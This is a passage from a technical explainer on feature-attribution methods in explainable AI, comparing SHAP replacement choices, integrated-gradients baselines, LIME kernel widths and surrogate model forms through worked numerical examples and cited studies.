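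At the other extreme, the explainer can compare the applicant only with near neighbours. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues propose a version of SHAP that gives nearby rows more weight. They tested it on a model that returns the third feature if either of the first two exceeds 1, and zero otherwise. The explained row had 1.001 in all three columns, and the population was spread evenly from −2 to 2. Ordinary SHAP gave the three features attributions of 0.09, 0.09 and 0.82, while their version gave 0.06, 0.07 and 0.08. The row's third value is well above the population average of zero but close to its neighbours' values.

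### A feature and its exact copy

Population draws and conditional draws give the same result when features are independent. When features are dependent, as real ones usually are, the two can lead to different conclusions about whether a feature matters at all. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses a very simple example. A model reads column $x_1$ and returns 1 for homeowners and 0 for everyone else. It ignores column $x_2$, which is an exact copy of $x_1$. Half of all customers own their home, and so does the applicant.

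| Features kept | Output, population draws | Output, conditional draws |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $x_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ only | 1/2 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley value of $x_1$** | **1/2** | **1/4** |
| **Shapley value of $x_2$** | **0** | **1/4** |

The two methods differ only in the third row, where the explainer keeps $x_2$ and draws $x_1$. Half of the draws are homeowners if they come from the whole population, but all of them are if they come only from customers who share the applicant's $x_2$. Population draws therefore give $x_1$ all the credit, while conditional draws split it equally between $x_1$, which the model uses, and $x_2$, which it doesn't.

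### True to the model or true to the data

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional draws. Because these are hard to compute, their software approximated them with population draws. Other researchers then tried to improve the approximation, but Janzing and colleagues consider this a mistake because they think SHAP should have been defined with population draws.

The argument depends on separating the customer from the row of numbers that the program receives. Customers who own a home tend to differ from other customers in many ways, but anyone can change one number in the row and leave the rest alone. An attribution is supposed to measure what each number does to the output, so the explainer should set some numbers by hand and let the others vary as they normally do, regardless of the values it set. In causal inference this is called an intervention, whereas conditional draws describe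 what one would expect after observing a value. The argument assumes only that the inputs produce the output, so it doesn't need a theory of how income affects debt.

Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments with linear models. They defined a feature's correct contribution as its weight times its distance from the mean, and population draws came closer to this than conditional draws did. But for a linear model, population draws give exactly this formula, so the experiments will not persuade anyone who doubts the definition.

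Sundararajan and Najmi object to conditional draws for a similar reason, that a feature the model never uses should score zero. They also found a practical problem when nobody else in the data has exactly the applicant's income, because "customers with the same income" then means the applicant alone. Whichever feature enters first gets all the credit, so averaging over all orders gives every feature an equal share. They demonstrated this with data on 442 diabetes patients and a linear model that used three of ten measurements. Conditional draws gave credit to the other seven, and after Sundararajan and Najmi added a tiny amount of noise to the data, all ten received identical scores. Treating nearly equal values as equal helps, but the scores then depend on how close two values must be to count as equal.

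Sundararajan and Najmi also show that the uniqueness theorem behind SHAP, as Lundberg and Lee stated it, omits a condition its proof needs. A method that adds the features in one fixed order and scores each by the change it causes in the model's output satisfies local accuracy, missingness and consistency too. The missing condition is symmetry, which requires features with the same effect to get the same score.

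Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, reply that neither method is right in general. Population draws are true to the model because they credit only the features it uses, while conditional draws are true to the data because they spread credit over all features that carry the same information.

They support this with one experiment for each side. In the first, they trained a logistic regression on loan data and let hypothetical applicants set up to ten features to the average, in order of the features' scores. The predicted risk of default fell far more when the scores came from population draws than from conditional draws. This was almost guaranteed, because the population score in such a model is the change in log odds from setting the feature to its average. The second experiment used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated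 drug response that depended on 40 of them. The model was a Lasso, which tends to keep one of several correlated genes and drop the others. The ranking from conditional draws recovered more of the 40 genes. The researchers could also spread credit across correlated genes by keeping population draws and switching to a kind of regression that retains such genes together. Biologists have this option because they can choose their model, but refused loan applicants do not.

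Fairness can be an argument for either conditional or population draws. Merrick and Taly imagine a moving company whose model recommends every man and no woman. Half of the applicants are men who lift well, 40% are men who don't, and 10% are women who don't. For a man who lifts well, conditional draws give 0.05 to sex and 0.05 to lifting, so the model appears to use lifting ability. Population draws give 0.10 to sex and 0 to lifting, which exposes the bias. Conditional draws are more useful when a model leaves out a feature but uses proxies for it. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model of mortality on survey data from 25,535 people and left out body mass index. Conditional draws still gave the index some credit, because it correlates with features the model did use, such as waist circumference. If the omitted feature had been race, this credit would have warned an auditor that other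 features were standing in for it, while population draws would have given race zero credit and so no warning.

Population scores, too, depend on the applicant pool as well as the model. If the removal firm hires only men who also lift well, the two conditions are equally necessary, yet population draws give 0.05 to sex and 0.45 to lifting. Sex scores low because nine in ten applicants are men, so being a man hardly distinguishes this applicant from the rest.

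Part of the disagreement arises because the two kinds of draws answer different questions. Population draws show what the program does with a feature's value, while conditional draws show how much that value reveals about the output. For theטsecond question, an attribution of a quarter to the copied column is reasonable, since someone who knows only $x_2$ can predict the output perfectly. An applicant may instead want to know what would happen if their income actually rose, along with everything that depends on it. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) addresses this question and separates a feature's direct effect from its effect through other features, but it requires assumptions about which features influence which. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) proposes showing the reader both the model's use of a feature and the feature's dependence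 on others. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as "a source of controversy".

Conditional scores can also make a feature look like a cause when it isn't one. In an example from *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026), a patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Both diabetes and carbohydrates raise the measured glucose. Conditional scores make a large breakfast look protective against diabetes, although it is only a harmless explanation for a high reading. Under the paper's equations, a patient with a reading of 130 has an 87% probability of diabetes if the carbohydrate intake was 40 and a 1% probability if it was 80.

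Martin and Haufe's alternative treats the other features as set by intervention and gives breakfast a score of zero, which is correct about the disease. But an accurate diagnostic model has to lower its estimate after a large breakfast, so the negative score correctly describes the model, and population draws would produce a negative score too. The error is reading that score as medical advice.

### Inputs that cannot exist

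Population draws mix the applicant's values with other people's and can produce combinations that never occur. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) gives the example of teenage grandmothers. In the homeowner example, the draws produce customers who own a home according to one column and don't according to its copy. This didn't affect the first model, which doesn't use $x_2$. A second model that returns $11x_1-10x_2$ gives every real customer the same result as the first, because the two columns always agree for real customers.

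Population draws nevertheless give this model scores of 5.5 for $x_1$ and −5 for $x_2$, where the first model got 0.5 and 0. The explainer has queried the model on customers with a 1 in one column and a 0 in the other, for whom it returns 11 or −10. The training data contain no such customers, so they don't determine what a model returns for them. The scores describe the program accurately, but a reader would conclude that the second column counts heavily against homeowners, although no homeowner has ever been worse off because of it. Conditional draws give 1/4 and 1/4 for both models. Because they avoid the impossible customers, they would not reveal which model will return extreme values when a clerk's typing error makes the two columns differ.

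Flexible models such as neural networks can behave just as arbitrarily away from their training data, and nobody has written down their formulas. In an experiment by Burger, an anomaly detector flagged 35.9% of LIME's altered rows. Such strange inputs may be useful to an engineer who wants to know how a program handles faulty records, but they are of little use to an applicant. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) concludes that both options have serious defects. Population draws query the model outside its data, and conditional draws require a further model of how the features are related, which adds its own errors.

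Much recent work tries to make the altered inputs realistic. *Which LIME should I trust?* lists LIME variants that sample from a learned model of the data or replace words with similar ones. Deleting words, LIME's usual method for text, can turn "The movie was bad" into "movie bad", which is unlike most text in a classifier's training data. *LIME-LLM* (2026) instead has a language model write fluent versions of the text while keeping the effects of individual words separate. For tabular data, *RelShap* (2026) fills gaps with values that respect the relations between columns. It takes these values from a lookup table, which may lack one that a new case needs unless the developer builds the lookup table from the full dataset.

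Requiring replacements to be realistic narrows the options but still leaves a choice. In "The movie was bad", replacing "bad" with "long" or "superb" gives equally fluent sentences, but "bad" will probably get a much larger score when the replacement is "superb". Realistic comparison cases also leave a choice. *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) selects background data that resemble the anomaly being explained, in order to preserve its context. However, feature values that the anomaly shares with its background get no attribution, so a closer resemblance leaves fewer differences to score.

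### The baseline of integrated gradients

Integrated gradients is a popular attribution method for neural networks that needs access to the model's gradients, meaning the rates at which the output changes with each input. It moves in a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$ and adds up the gradients on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

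Integrated gradients uses less odd intermediate inputs than a Shapley calculation does. If the baseline is a black image, the intermediate inputs are darker versions of the photograph, whereas Shapley values require patchworks of black and original pixels. The two methods can give different attributions even with the same baseline. For the function $(x_1+x_2)^3$ at the point (5, 1), with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients attributes 180 to $x_1$ and 36 to $x_2$, while the Shapley values are 170 and 46.

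Because of the factor $(x_i-x_i')$, a feature that equals its baseline always scores zero. If the baseline is a black image, black pixels score zero even if the network recognises a penguin by its black back. Similarly, with an average baseline, features at their average values score zero. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) used the mean state of a simulated physical system as the baseline, and all the variables showed little importance near the centre of the system's range. It also warns that a mean state may never occur in reality. A zero baseline can be worse, for example when the feature is a density, and *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which computes Shapley values for models of physical systems, recommends a mean baseline in such cases.

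Researchers disagree on whether a correct baseline exists. Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, require a neutral baseline, which they define as an input on the decision boundary, where the network favours neither class. Their algorithm searches for the boundary and picks one point on it for each input by a fixed criterion. They tested it on synthetic data.

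Attributions depend heavily on the choice of baseline, even among baselines that give a neutral output. Suppose the bank in the income-and-debt example approves anyone who scores at least 30. An income of 50 with a debt of 10 and an income of 40 with a debt of 5 both lie on the boundary. The applicant's contributions are −10 for income and 0 for debt relative to the first baseline, but 0 and −10 relative to the second. *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (2026) rejects the demand for a neutral output, partly because it makes no sense for a network that returns the coordinates of a box around an object. It allows any baseline, as long as users read the scores as explaining the difference in output from that baseline. *FRInGe* (2026) reviews methods that average over many baselines. Averaging reduces the dependence on any single baseline but may hide opposite effects, as in the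 bicycle example.

Benchmarks are an uncertain guide to choosing a baseline. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compared baselines on 500 photographs, using a measure of explanation quality where higher is better. Integrated gradients scored 0.156 with a black image, 0.272 with an average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph. The paper's own method, which takes a different path from baseline to input, varied much less, from 0.314 to 0.345, and did best with the black image. *OperatorSHAP* found that changing the baseline made no meaningful difference to measured faithfulness, but warns that the resulting maps may not even correlate. Two quite different explanations can therefore pass the same test while answering different questions, so *OperatorSHAP* advises researchers to report the baseline with the scores.

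### Eight replacements in front of fraud analysts

Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, tested how much the choice of replacement affects users. They computed Shapley values with eight kinds of replacement, including zero and mean baselines, population draws and conditional draws. Thirty-seven people, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews of cases from five datasets, deciding whether each case was a risk. Some cases came without an explanation, but the display was otherwise the same.

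No method of replacing missing features made participants' decisions reliably more accurate, but several made participants more confident. Compared with no explanation, the odds of a higher confidence rating were about 1.5 times as great with the mean baseline and 1.6 times as great with conditional draws. Participants found the charts clearest when the explainer drew each missing column separately from the population, a method that produces many combinations of values no real customer could have. They found the zero baseline the most confusing, although it had done best on one of the standard computer tests, which removes the top-ranked features and measures how far the model's certainty falls.

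Explanations that compared each case only with cases that had a particular model output also received low ratings for clarity. Merrick and Taly recommend a similar comparison for refused applicants, but this result may not count against their advice, because they want the user to pose the question before seeing the scores. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues deliberately used the same display for all eight methods, so their study did not test whether a chart built around a stated comparison would be easier to understand.

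## Kernel width and the size of the neighbourhood

LIME's kernel width determines how quickly an altered input loses weight in the fit as its distance from the explained input grows. This setting is supposed to make the explanation local.

### The default width

For tables, the library's source code, which Hugging Face's *lime tabular* reproduces, computes the weight as

$$\pi=\sqrt{\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),\qquad \sigma=0.75\sqrt{M},$$

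where $D$ is the Euclidean distance from the explained row and $M$ the number of columns. The formula in the original LIME paper has no square root, so a width of 1 in the software corresponds to a width of 1.41 in the paper. LIME's documentation lists further defaults of 0.25 for images and 25 for texts, both for a cosine distance, and gives no reason for any of these figures.

Molnar asks in *LIME* where the 0.75 in the default kernel width comes from. *The metric-aware kernel-width choice for LIME* (Barrera-Vicent, Paluzo-Hidalgo and Gutiérrez-Naranjo, 2023) gives a partial answer. Two strings of $M$ ones and zeros can be at most $\sqrt M$ apart, so the default width, $0.75\sqrt M$, is 75% of the greatest possible distance. This explains the square root but not why the fraction is 75% rather than, say, 25%.

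LIME's default neighbourhood is not very local, because its kernel width is three-quarters of the distance to the furthest possible row. When LIME bins a table with $M$ columns, a row that differs from the explained one in $m$ bins lies at distance $\sqrt m$ and gets a weight of $\exp(-m/(1.125M))$. Even a row that differs in every column gets a weight of 0.41. With quartile bins, 25% of the rows in an unweighted sample fall in the same bin as the explained row in any given column. The default weights raise this share to only 26.7% in a table with 10 columns and 25.6% in one with 30. On a table of ordinary size, LIME's default explanation therefore hardly differs from an unweighted regression on rows from the whole range of the data.

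The effect of the kernel width also depends on the distance measure. Barrera-Vicent and colleagues explained a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) trained on 30 measurements of breast tumours. They first replaced the Euclidean distance, which is $\sqrt m$ for these strings, with the Manhattan distance, which is $m$, without changing the width. An index of agreement between repeated runs fell from 99.39 to 9.48, because a typical row received a weight of about $e^{-15}$, or three ten-millionths, and the few closest rows determined the fit. When they changed the width to $0.75M$, the index recovered to 99.35. Feature ranks then differed by an average of 0.19 places between the Euclidean and Manhattan rankings, compared with 8.69 before the correction.

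Two papers by specialists misquote LIME's default kernel width. Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022), in *S-LIME*, give it as 0.75 for any table, and Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, give it as $\sqrt{0.75M}$ for a table with $M$ columns. For 30 columns, the published widths would be 0.75 and 4.74, while the code uses 4.11.

### One curve, three slopes

A single-feature model is enough to show that the width can reverse a score. Take $f(x)=x^3-3x$, explained at $x=0$. The curve falls between −1 and 1 and rises everywhere else. Suppose that the samples, once weighted, follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$. Then $\mathbb{E}[x^2]=s^2$ and $\mathbb{E}[x^4]=3s^4$, and the least-squares line has the slope

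$$b=\frac{\mathbb{E}[x f(x)]}{\mathbb{E}[x^2]}=\frac{3s^4-3s^2}{s^2}=3s^2-3 .$$

| Spread $s$ of the weighted samples | Fitted slope | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −2.25 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.46 |

$R^2$ is the share of the variation in the target model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces within its neighbourhood. Here it equals $3(s^2-1)^2/(5s^4-6s^2+3)$.

A reader who sees −2.25 will conclude that raising the feature lowers the output, which is true for small changes. A reader who sees 9 will conclude that raising the feature raises the output, which is true for large changes, such as a move from 0 to 3, which raises the output by 18. A value of 0 is the most misleading, because it suggests that the model ignores its only feature. All three values look equally authoritative in the chart.

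The spread $s$ depends on the kernel width and on how widely the explainer samples. If the raw samples have a standard deviation of $\tau$, their density is proportional to $\exp(-x^2/2\tau^2)$. Multiplying this by the weight $\exp(-x^2/2\sigma^2)$ gives another normal curve, with

$$\frac{1}{s^2}=\frac{1}{\tau^2}+\frac{1}{\sigma^2}.$$

The fitted slopes for a few combinations are:

| Spread $\tau$ of the raw samples | $\sigma=0.5$ | $\sigma=1$ | $\sigma=2$ |
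|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.40 | −1.50 | −0.60 |
| 2 | −2.29 | −0.60 | 3.00 |
| 4 | −2.26 | −0.18 | 6.60 |

Since $s$ is always smaller than $\tau$, no kernel width can produce a positive slope when the samples have a spread of 1. A reader therefore needs both the kernel width and the sampling distribution to know how large the neighbourhood was.

The library's default makes this dependence hard to notice. With binning switched off, the software measures distance in standard deviations of the training data and samples with that same standard deviation. For one column, the default then gives $s=0.6\tau$. The slope is −1.92 if the training data have a standard deviation of 1 and +1.32 if they have a standard deviation of 2. A lender that gave the explainer records from a more varied group of customers could see the sign change, even with the same target model, applicant and width setting.

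The same happens with trained models. Kopper's *LIME and Neighborhood* fits a random forest to simulated data with a wave-shaped effect and explains one point where the curve is falling. A width of 0.08 gave a slope of −4.5, close to the local trend, and a width of 2 gave an average slope of +0.64. A figure in Molnar's chapter explains one prediction at $x=1.6$ with three widths. The feature has a negative effect, a positive effect or no effect depending on the width, and Molnar does not say which is the "true" local effect.

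### Rankings when features are only on or off

Many surrogates see only whether each feature is present. Suppose a model adds 0.7 to a risk score for a missed payment ($z_1$), and adds 1 if the applicant has both a new job ($z_2$) and a large loan ($z_3$):

$$f=0.7z_1+z_2z_3 .$$

Suppose each feature is present independently with probability $p$ in the weighted samples. A feature's least-squares coefficient is then the average output with the feature minus the average output without it. The missed payment has a coefficient of 0.7 for any $p$. The new job and the large loan each have a coefficient of $p$, because each adds 1 when the other is present and nothing otherwise. The missed payment therefore ranks first at $p=0.5$ and last at $p=0.9$.

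The kernel width determines $p$. Each missing feature adds 1 to the squared distance, which multiplies the weight by $e^{-1/(2\sigma^2)}$. If the raw samples keep each feature half the time, then

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-1/(2\sigma^2)}} .$$

| Kernel width | $p$ | Missed payment | New job, large loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 each |
| 1.30 (default for three columns) | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.57 each |
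| 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.71 each |
| 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.90 each |

A practitioner who assumed the default kernel width was 0.75 regardless of the number of columns would get a different ranking from one who used the code's actual default.

The same reasoning explains the bars in the refusal letter at the beginning. With the joint effect of 0.30, the scores for income and debt are $0.10+0.3p$ and $0.20+0.3p$. Halving the weight for every replaced figure corresponds to $p=2/3$, which gives the 0.30 and 0.40 that the applicant saw. As the kernel narrows and $p$ approaches 1, the scores approach 0.40 and 0.50. These are the amounts by which the bank's estimate falls when only the income or only the debt returns to an ordinary figure. With a very narrow kernel, the letter would have correctly shown the applicant that an ordinary income brings the estimate down to 0.40, under the bank's limit.

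Garreau and von Luxburg proved that LIME's default version for tables behaves this way with any bounded target model. As the number of samples grows, each coefficient converges to a value they give in closed form, which amounts to the weighted average output for rows in the explained bin minus the weighted average for rows outside it. The width therefore changes scores only through joint effects, so it has no influence on those of a purely additive model, just as the missed payment kept its 0.7.

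A feature's opposing effects can also cancel out in its coefficient at certain kernel widths. Consider $f=-0.6z_1+z_1z_2$. The first feature lowers the output by 0.6 on its own but raises it by 0.4 when the second is present. Its coefficient is $p-0.6$, which is −0.1 for a very wide kernel and 0.3 at $p=0.9$. In a table with two columns, each split at the median, the library's default width is 1.06 and the coefficient is 0.009. Anyone reading that coefficient would think the first feature irrelevant, although it changes the output substantially whether or not the second is present.

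### The weights in Kernel SHAP

Kernel SHAP, which runs LIME's regression with different weights, has no width to choose. It also doesn't bin the features, as Garreau and von Luxburg note. For a string $z'$ that keeps $|z'|$ of the $M$ features, Lundberg and Lee's kernel is

$$\pi(z')=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)} .$$

The formula gives infinite weight to the strings of all zeros and all ones. Between these extremes, the weights fall and then rise again as more features are dropped. With ten features, a string that drops one gets a weight of 0.1, a string that drops five gets 0.0014, and a string that drops nine gets 0.1 again. So unlike LIME, which weights inputs by their closeness to the original, Kernel SHAP gives an almost completely altered input as much weight as a barely altered one.

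For the risk score with the missed payment, Kernel SHAP returns 0.7, 0.5 and 0.5. The last two values equal the average of $p$ between 0 and 1 because, for any target model, a feature's Shapley value is its coefficient under the "present with probability $p$" scheme, averaged evenly over every $p$. In effect, Kernel SHAP avoids choosing a neighbourhood size by averaging over all of them.

Because the axioms determine these weights, two analysts who agree on the units and on the replacement for missing features will get the same scores, apart from sampling error. Those scores will add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline output. With LIME, the analysts would also have to agree on a kernel width, and they have no principle for choosing one.

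But the axioms don't establish that the reader needs an average over all neighbourhoods. In the loan case, restoring income and restoring debt have separate effects of 0.40 and 0.50. These total 0.90, but the applicant's estimate is only 0.60 above the baseline, so no method that satisfies local accuracy can report both effects.

For a curve, SHAP measures something different from LIME. If the background data are symmetric around zero, SHAP gives the only feature of $x^3-3x$ a score of zero at $x=0$, however widely the data are spread. The output there equals the average output, so there is no difference to attribute. Gaudel and colleagues therefore treat the two tools as complementary. LIME roughly estimates how fast the output changes near the input, while SHAP divides up the difference between the output and a baseline.

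### A linear model with a vanishing feature

The kernel width affects LIME's coefficients even when the target model is linear. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, studied a version of LIME that bins the features but measures distance on the original values. They found that the coefficients are proportional to the model's true slopes, and that features the model doesn't use get zero, up to sampling noise. However, the factor of proportionality depends on the width and differs from feature to feature.

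Garreau and von Luxburg give an example in which the model is $10x_1-10x_2$ and ignores eight other features. At a kernel width of 1, LIME gave the two active features coefficients of 11.4 and −4.1, though the model gives them weights of equal size. At a width of 0.53, only the second feature disappeared from the explanation. They therefore advise against drawing strong conclusions from the size of LIME's coefficients.

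The cause is an interaction between the kernel and the bins. A score compares rows inside the explained bin with rows on either side of it. Suppose the model is $10x$, the data are standard normal and the explained value is 0.5, so its quartile bin runs from 0 to 0.67. A wide kernel centres the weighted samples near the data's mean, so most of the outside rows lie below the bin and have lower outputs. A narrow kernel centres them near 0.5, which is closer to the bin's upper edge, so the rows above the bin raise the outside average. The formula in the paper gives a score of 1.3 at a width of 1, zero at 0.69 and −1.1 at 0.5, although the model's slope is 10 throughout.

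The library's default distance avoids this reversal because it counts mismatched bins and treats rows above and below the bin alike. The reversal would return if a user who wanted finer locality kept the bins but switched to distances on the original values.

### Too narrow and too wide

Even if narrow kernels come closest to the effect of changing one feature, making the kernel too narrow reduces the surrogate to a constant. Gaudel and colleagues explained a random forest trained on wine data, with binning off. At a width of 0.1, every coefficient was zero, because nearly all the weight sat on the explained row itself and a constant fits a single row perfectly. Widths of 0.75 and 100 both produced non-zero coefficients but ranked the features differently.

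The collapse is unavoidable because LIME fits its surrogate by ridge regression, which adds a small penalty for large coefficients. With on/off features and a kernel width of 0.1, a row with one feature changed has a weight of $e^{-50}$, or about $2\times10^{-22}$. Even 5,000 such rows contribute almost nothing to the loss, so the penalty shrinks the coefficients to zero. A user who sees only the chart could conclude that the model doesn't rely on any particular feature.

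In Kopper's simulations, the range of usable kernel widths depended on the shape of the target model. When the model was linear, any width that wasn't too small recovered the right coefficients. In another simulation, one feature had a slope of 5 up to a threshold and no effect beyond it. Widths between about 0.1 and 0.7 recovered the local slope. With smaller widths, the coefficients varied wildly from run to run, and with larger widths they approached 2.5, the average slope over the feature's whole range. With a more complicated curve, fewer widths worked. Kopper concludes that the best width is the smallest one that still gives stable coefficients.

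That rule was difficult to apply to real data. Using a random forest that predicted daily bicycle rentals, Kopper recorded which three features LIME selected at widths from almost 0 to 20. For one day, LIME consistently selected temperature, wind speed and the weather situation at widths between 0.5 and 1. For several other days, there was no such range. The selection was erratic at small widths, then switched directly to the features that matter across the whole dataset. The stable explanations were mostly global, so a user who checked only for stability would tend to choose an explanation with little information about the particular day.

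Laugel and colleagues (2018) traced a related problem to LIME's sampling. According to the lecture slides *LIME Pitfalls*, from Interpretable Machine Learning, they found that features that influence predictions across the whole input space can hide features that matter only locally, even when the kernel is narrow. In a decision tree, for example, splits near the root affect every prediction and can hide the effect of splits near the leaves, which affect only a few. On a standard test set of two interlocking half-moons, LIME's boundary pointed in the wrong direction with every kernel shown.

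Their alternative is to find the closest input that the target model puts in the other class and to sample around that point. This makes sense for a refused applicant. The applicant with an estimate of 0.80 may be in a region where small changes don't affect the estimate, and probably wants to know what matters near the bank's limit of 0.45. But the resulting scores describe the model's behaviour near the boundary rather than at the applicant's own position, and a chart of them would have to be labelled accordingly. The method also needs a class boundary, so it doesn't work for models that predict a temperature or a price.

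### Methods that choose the neighbourhood

s-LIME, the method that Gaudel and colleagues propose, changes the sampling so that narrow neighbourhoods remain usable. LIME first draws samples without regard to the width and then discards most of them by giving them almost no weight. s-LIME draws its samples at distances that match the width and weights them equally. For images it no longer switches a segment fully on or off but fades it part of the way towards black. As the neighbourhood shrinks, the coefficients approach the target model's gradient instead of collapsing to zero.

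Gaudel and colleagues compared the two methods on images, time series and tables, choosing for each the width with the highest average $R^2$. For some of the models they knew which features the model really used, and could measure recall, the share of those features that the explanation listed as most important. The results for two tabular datasets, one on defendants in the US (COMPAS) and one on diabetes, were:

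| Data and target model | $R^2$, LIME | $R^2$, s-LIME | Recall, LIME | Recall, s-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Diabetes, logistic regression | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| COMPAS, decision tree | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Diabetes, decision tree | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

The gains in recall for logistic regression are convincing, but the gains in $R^2$ are less so, because each method's $R^2$ is measured over its own neighbourhood, and almost any smooth curve looks straight in a small enough one. In the example of $x^3-3x$, $R^2$ approaches 1 as $s$ approaches 0. Choosing the width by $R^2$ therefore favours the smallest neighbourhood for smooth models, whether or not readers care about tiny changes in the input.

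s-LIME brings no real improvement for decision trees. A tree's output is flat between its splits, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere, and a small neighbourhood yields an accurate but useless row of zeros. This is a serious limitation for credit models, many of which are tree ensembles. s-LIME also can't handle text, since a word can't be partly present. It still requires a kernel width, and for a neural network that classified time series, the best value differed by a factor of 200 among three inputs.

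OptiLIME, which Visani, Bagli and Chesani proposed in 2020, keeps LIME's sampling but searches for a suitable width for each explained row. It builds on the finding that wider kernels give more stable explanations. Porcari, Breschi and Formentin, in *AutoLIME and PWA-LIME*, describe the method as maximising stability subject to a prescribed level of $R^2$. The user has to choose that level instead of a width, and the choice can matter just as much. For $x^3-3x$, suppose that stability always improves with width. A required $R^2$ of 0.9 limits $s$ to at most 0.54 and gives a slope of −2.1. A required $R^2$ of 0.4 allows any $s$ above 1.73, so the search would take the widest neighbourhood that the samples permit and could return a steep positive slope.

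Porcari and colleagues object to the fixed level because it imposes a rigid trade-off. Their AutoLIME, presented in December 2025, solves two nested problems. The inner one fits LIME's surrogate for a given width. The outer one adjusts the width to minimise the surrogate's errors over the samples, after dividing the errors by their overall spread and limiting the influence of outliers. Because of this division, the criterion responds less to the size of the errors than to how often relatively large ones occur.

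They tested AutoLIME on a small neural network that predicts the motion of an unbalanced disk. It chose a wide neighbourhood where the network was almost linear and a narrow one where it was strongly curved, as it should. The kernel settings were 0.256 and 3.377 respectively, compared with a standard setting of 1, where a larger number means a narrower kernel. They show only plots of these two cases and report no measured gain in fidelity or stability. The samples in the second case were also spread about twice as widely as in the first, so the network's curvature may not be the only reason for the narrower kernel.

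*MASALA* (Anwar, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024) abandons the kernel altogether. It divides each feature's range into stretches where the target model's output follows a roughly straight line, then fits the surrogate to the data points that fall in the same stretch as the explained row on every feature. On a dataset about the remaining life of aircraft engines, the surrogate's average error at the explained row was 35.9, compared with 67.0 for LIME at the best of four widths. On hourly weather data, LIME did better at a width of 0.1, with an error of 0.0 compared with 0.5 for MASALA.

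That zero reflects a weakness in the measure, because Anwar and colleagues compare the surrogate with the target model only at the explained row. If the kernel is so narrow that no other row counts, the two will almost always match there. LIME's scores at this width were erratic, with a consistency of 0.54 across repeated runs. MASALA's consistency was a perfect 1.00 because it computes the stretches once and reuses them. MASALA also has thresholds, including the distance within which it searches for a linear trend, but they report that these matter less than LIME's width.

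Molnar calls the choice of neighbourhood LIME's biggest problem for tabular data, and advises users to try several kernel settings and see whether the explanations make sense. This is a sensible way to discover how fragile an explanation is, but a risky way to choose one, because an analyst who expects high income to lower the risk of default will find the width that shows this more sensible than the width that shows the reverse. Showing the scores for a range of widths avoids this temptation. For $x^3-3x$, a reader would learn more about the model from a chart with −2.25 for small changes and 9 for large ones than from either number alone.

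## Linear, tree, rule and global surrogates

A surrogate can show only what its form can express, even when the neighbourhood is well chosen. Sokol and colleagues note in their teaching materials that the choice between a linear model and a tree determines the type and role of the explanation.

Suppose a bank's fraud filter depends only on whether a customer has recently changed their home address and whether they have recently changed their billing address. It returns 1 for an alert and 0 otherwise. This customer has changed both. The table compares three possible filters. The first raises an alert only if both addresses have changed, the second if at least one has changed, and the third if exactly one has changed, since the two may then no longer match. A missing feature means an unchanged address, and all four combinations have equal weight. The leave-one-out score for an address is how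 much the output falls when that address goes back to unchanged and the other stays as it is.

| | Both needed | Either suffices | Exactly one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output for this customer | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Linear coefficients | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 0 |
| Intercept | −1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| $R^2$ | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Shapley values | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 0 |
| Leave-one-out scores | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | −1, −1 |

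The first two filters have the same coefficients, the same Shapley values and the same $R^2$. Only the linear surrogate's intercept differs, and a chart of the coefficients leaves it out. SHAP's starting value, the output with both addresses unchanged, is 0 for both filters, so its explanations are identical. Changing only one address would have prevented the alert with the first filter and made no difference with the second, but a customer who sees two equal bars might conclude that it would have halved the risk of an alert.

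For the third filter, both bars are zero, so a reader would conclude that the filter ignores addresses, when it actually uses only addresses. Adding the surrogate's $R^2$ of 0 to the chart would alert the reader to the problem.

Leave-one-out scores distinguish all three filters but can mislead readers in other ways. The scores of 1 and 1 correctly show that leaving either address unchanged would have prevented the alert. The scores of 0 and 0 suggest that the addresses had nothing to do with the alert, when they were the only reason for it. A filter that raised an alert for every customer would also get two zeros. The scores of −1 and −1 correctly show that undoing either change would trigger an alert, but a reader who adds them up will expect an even stronger response to undoing both, when undoing both would trigger no alert.

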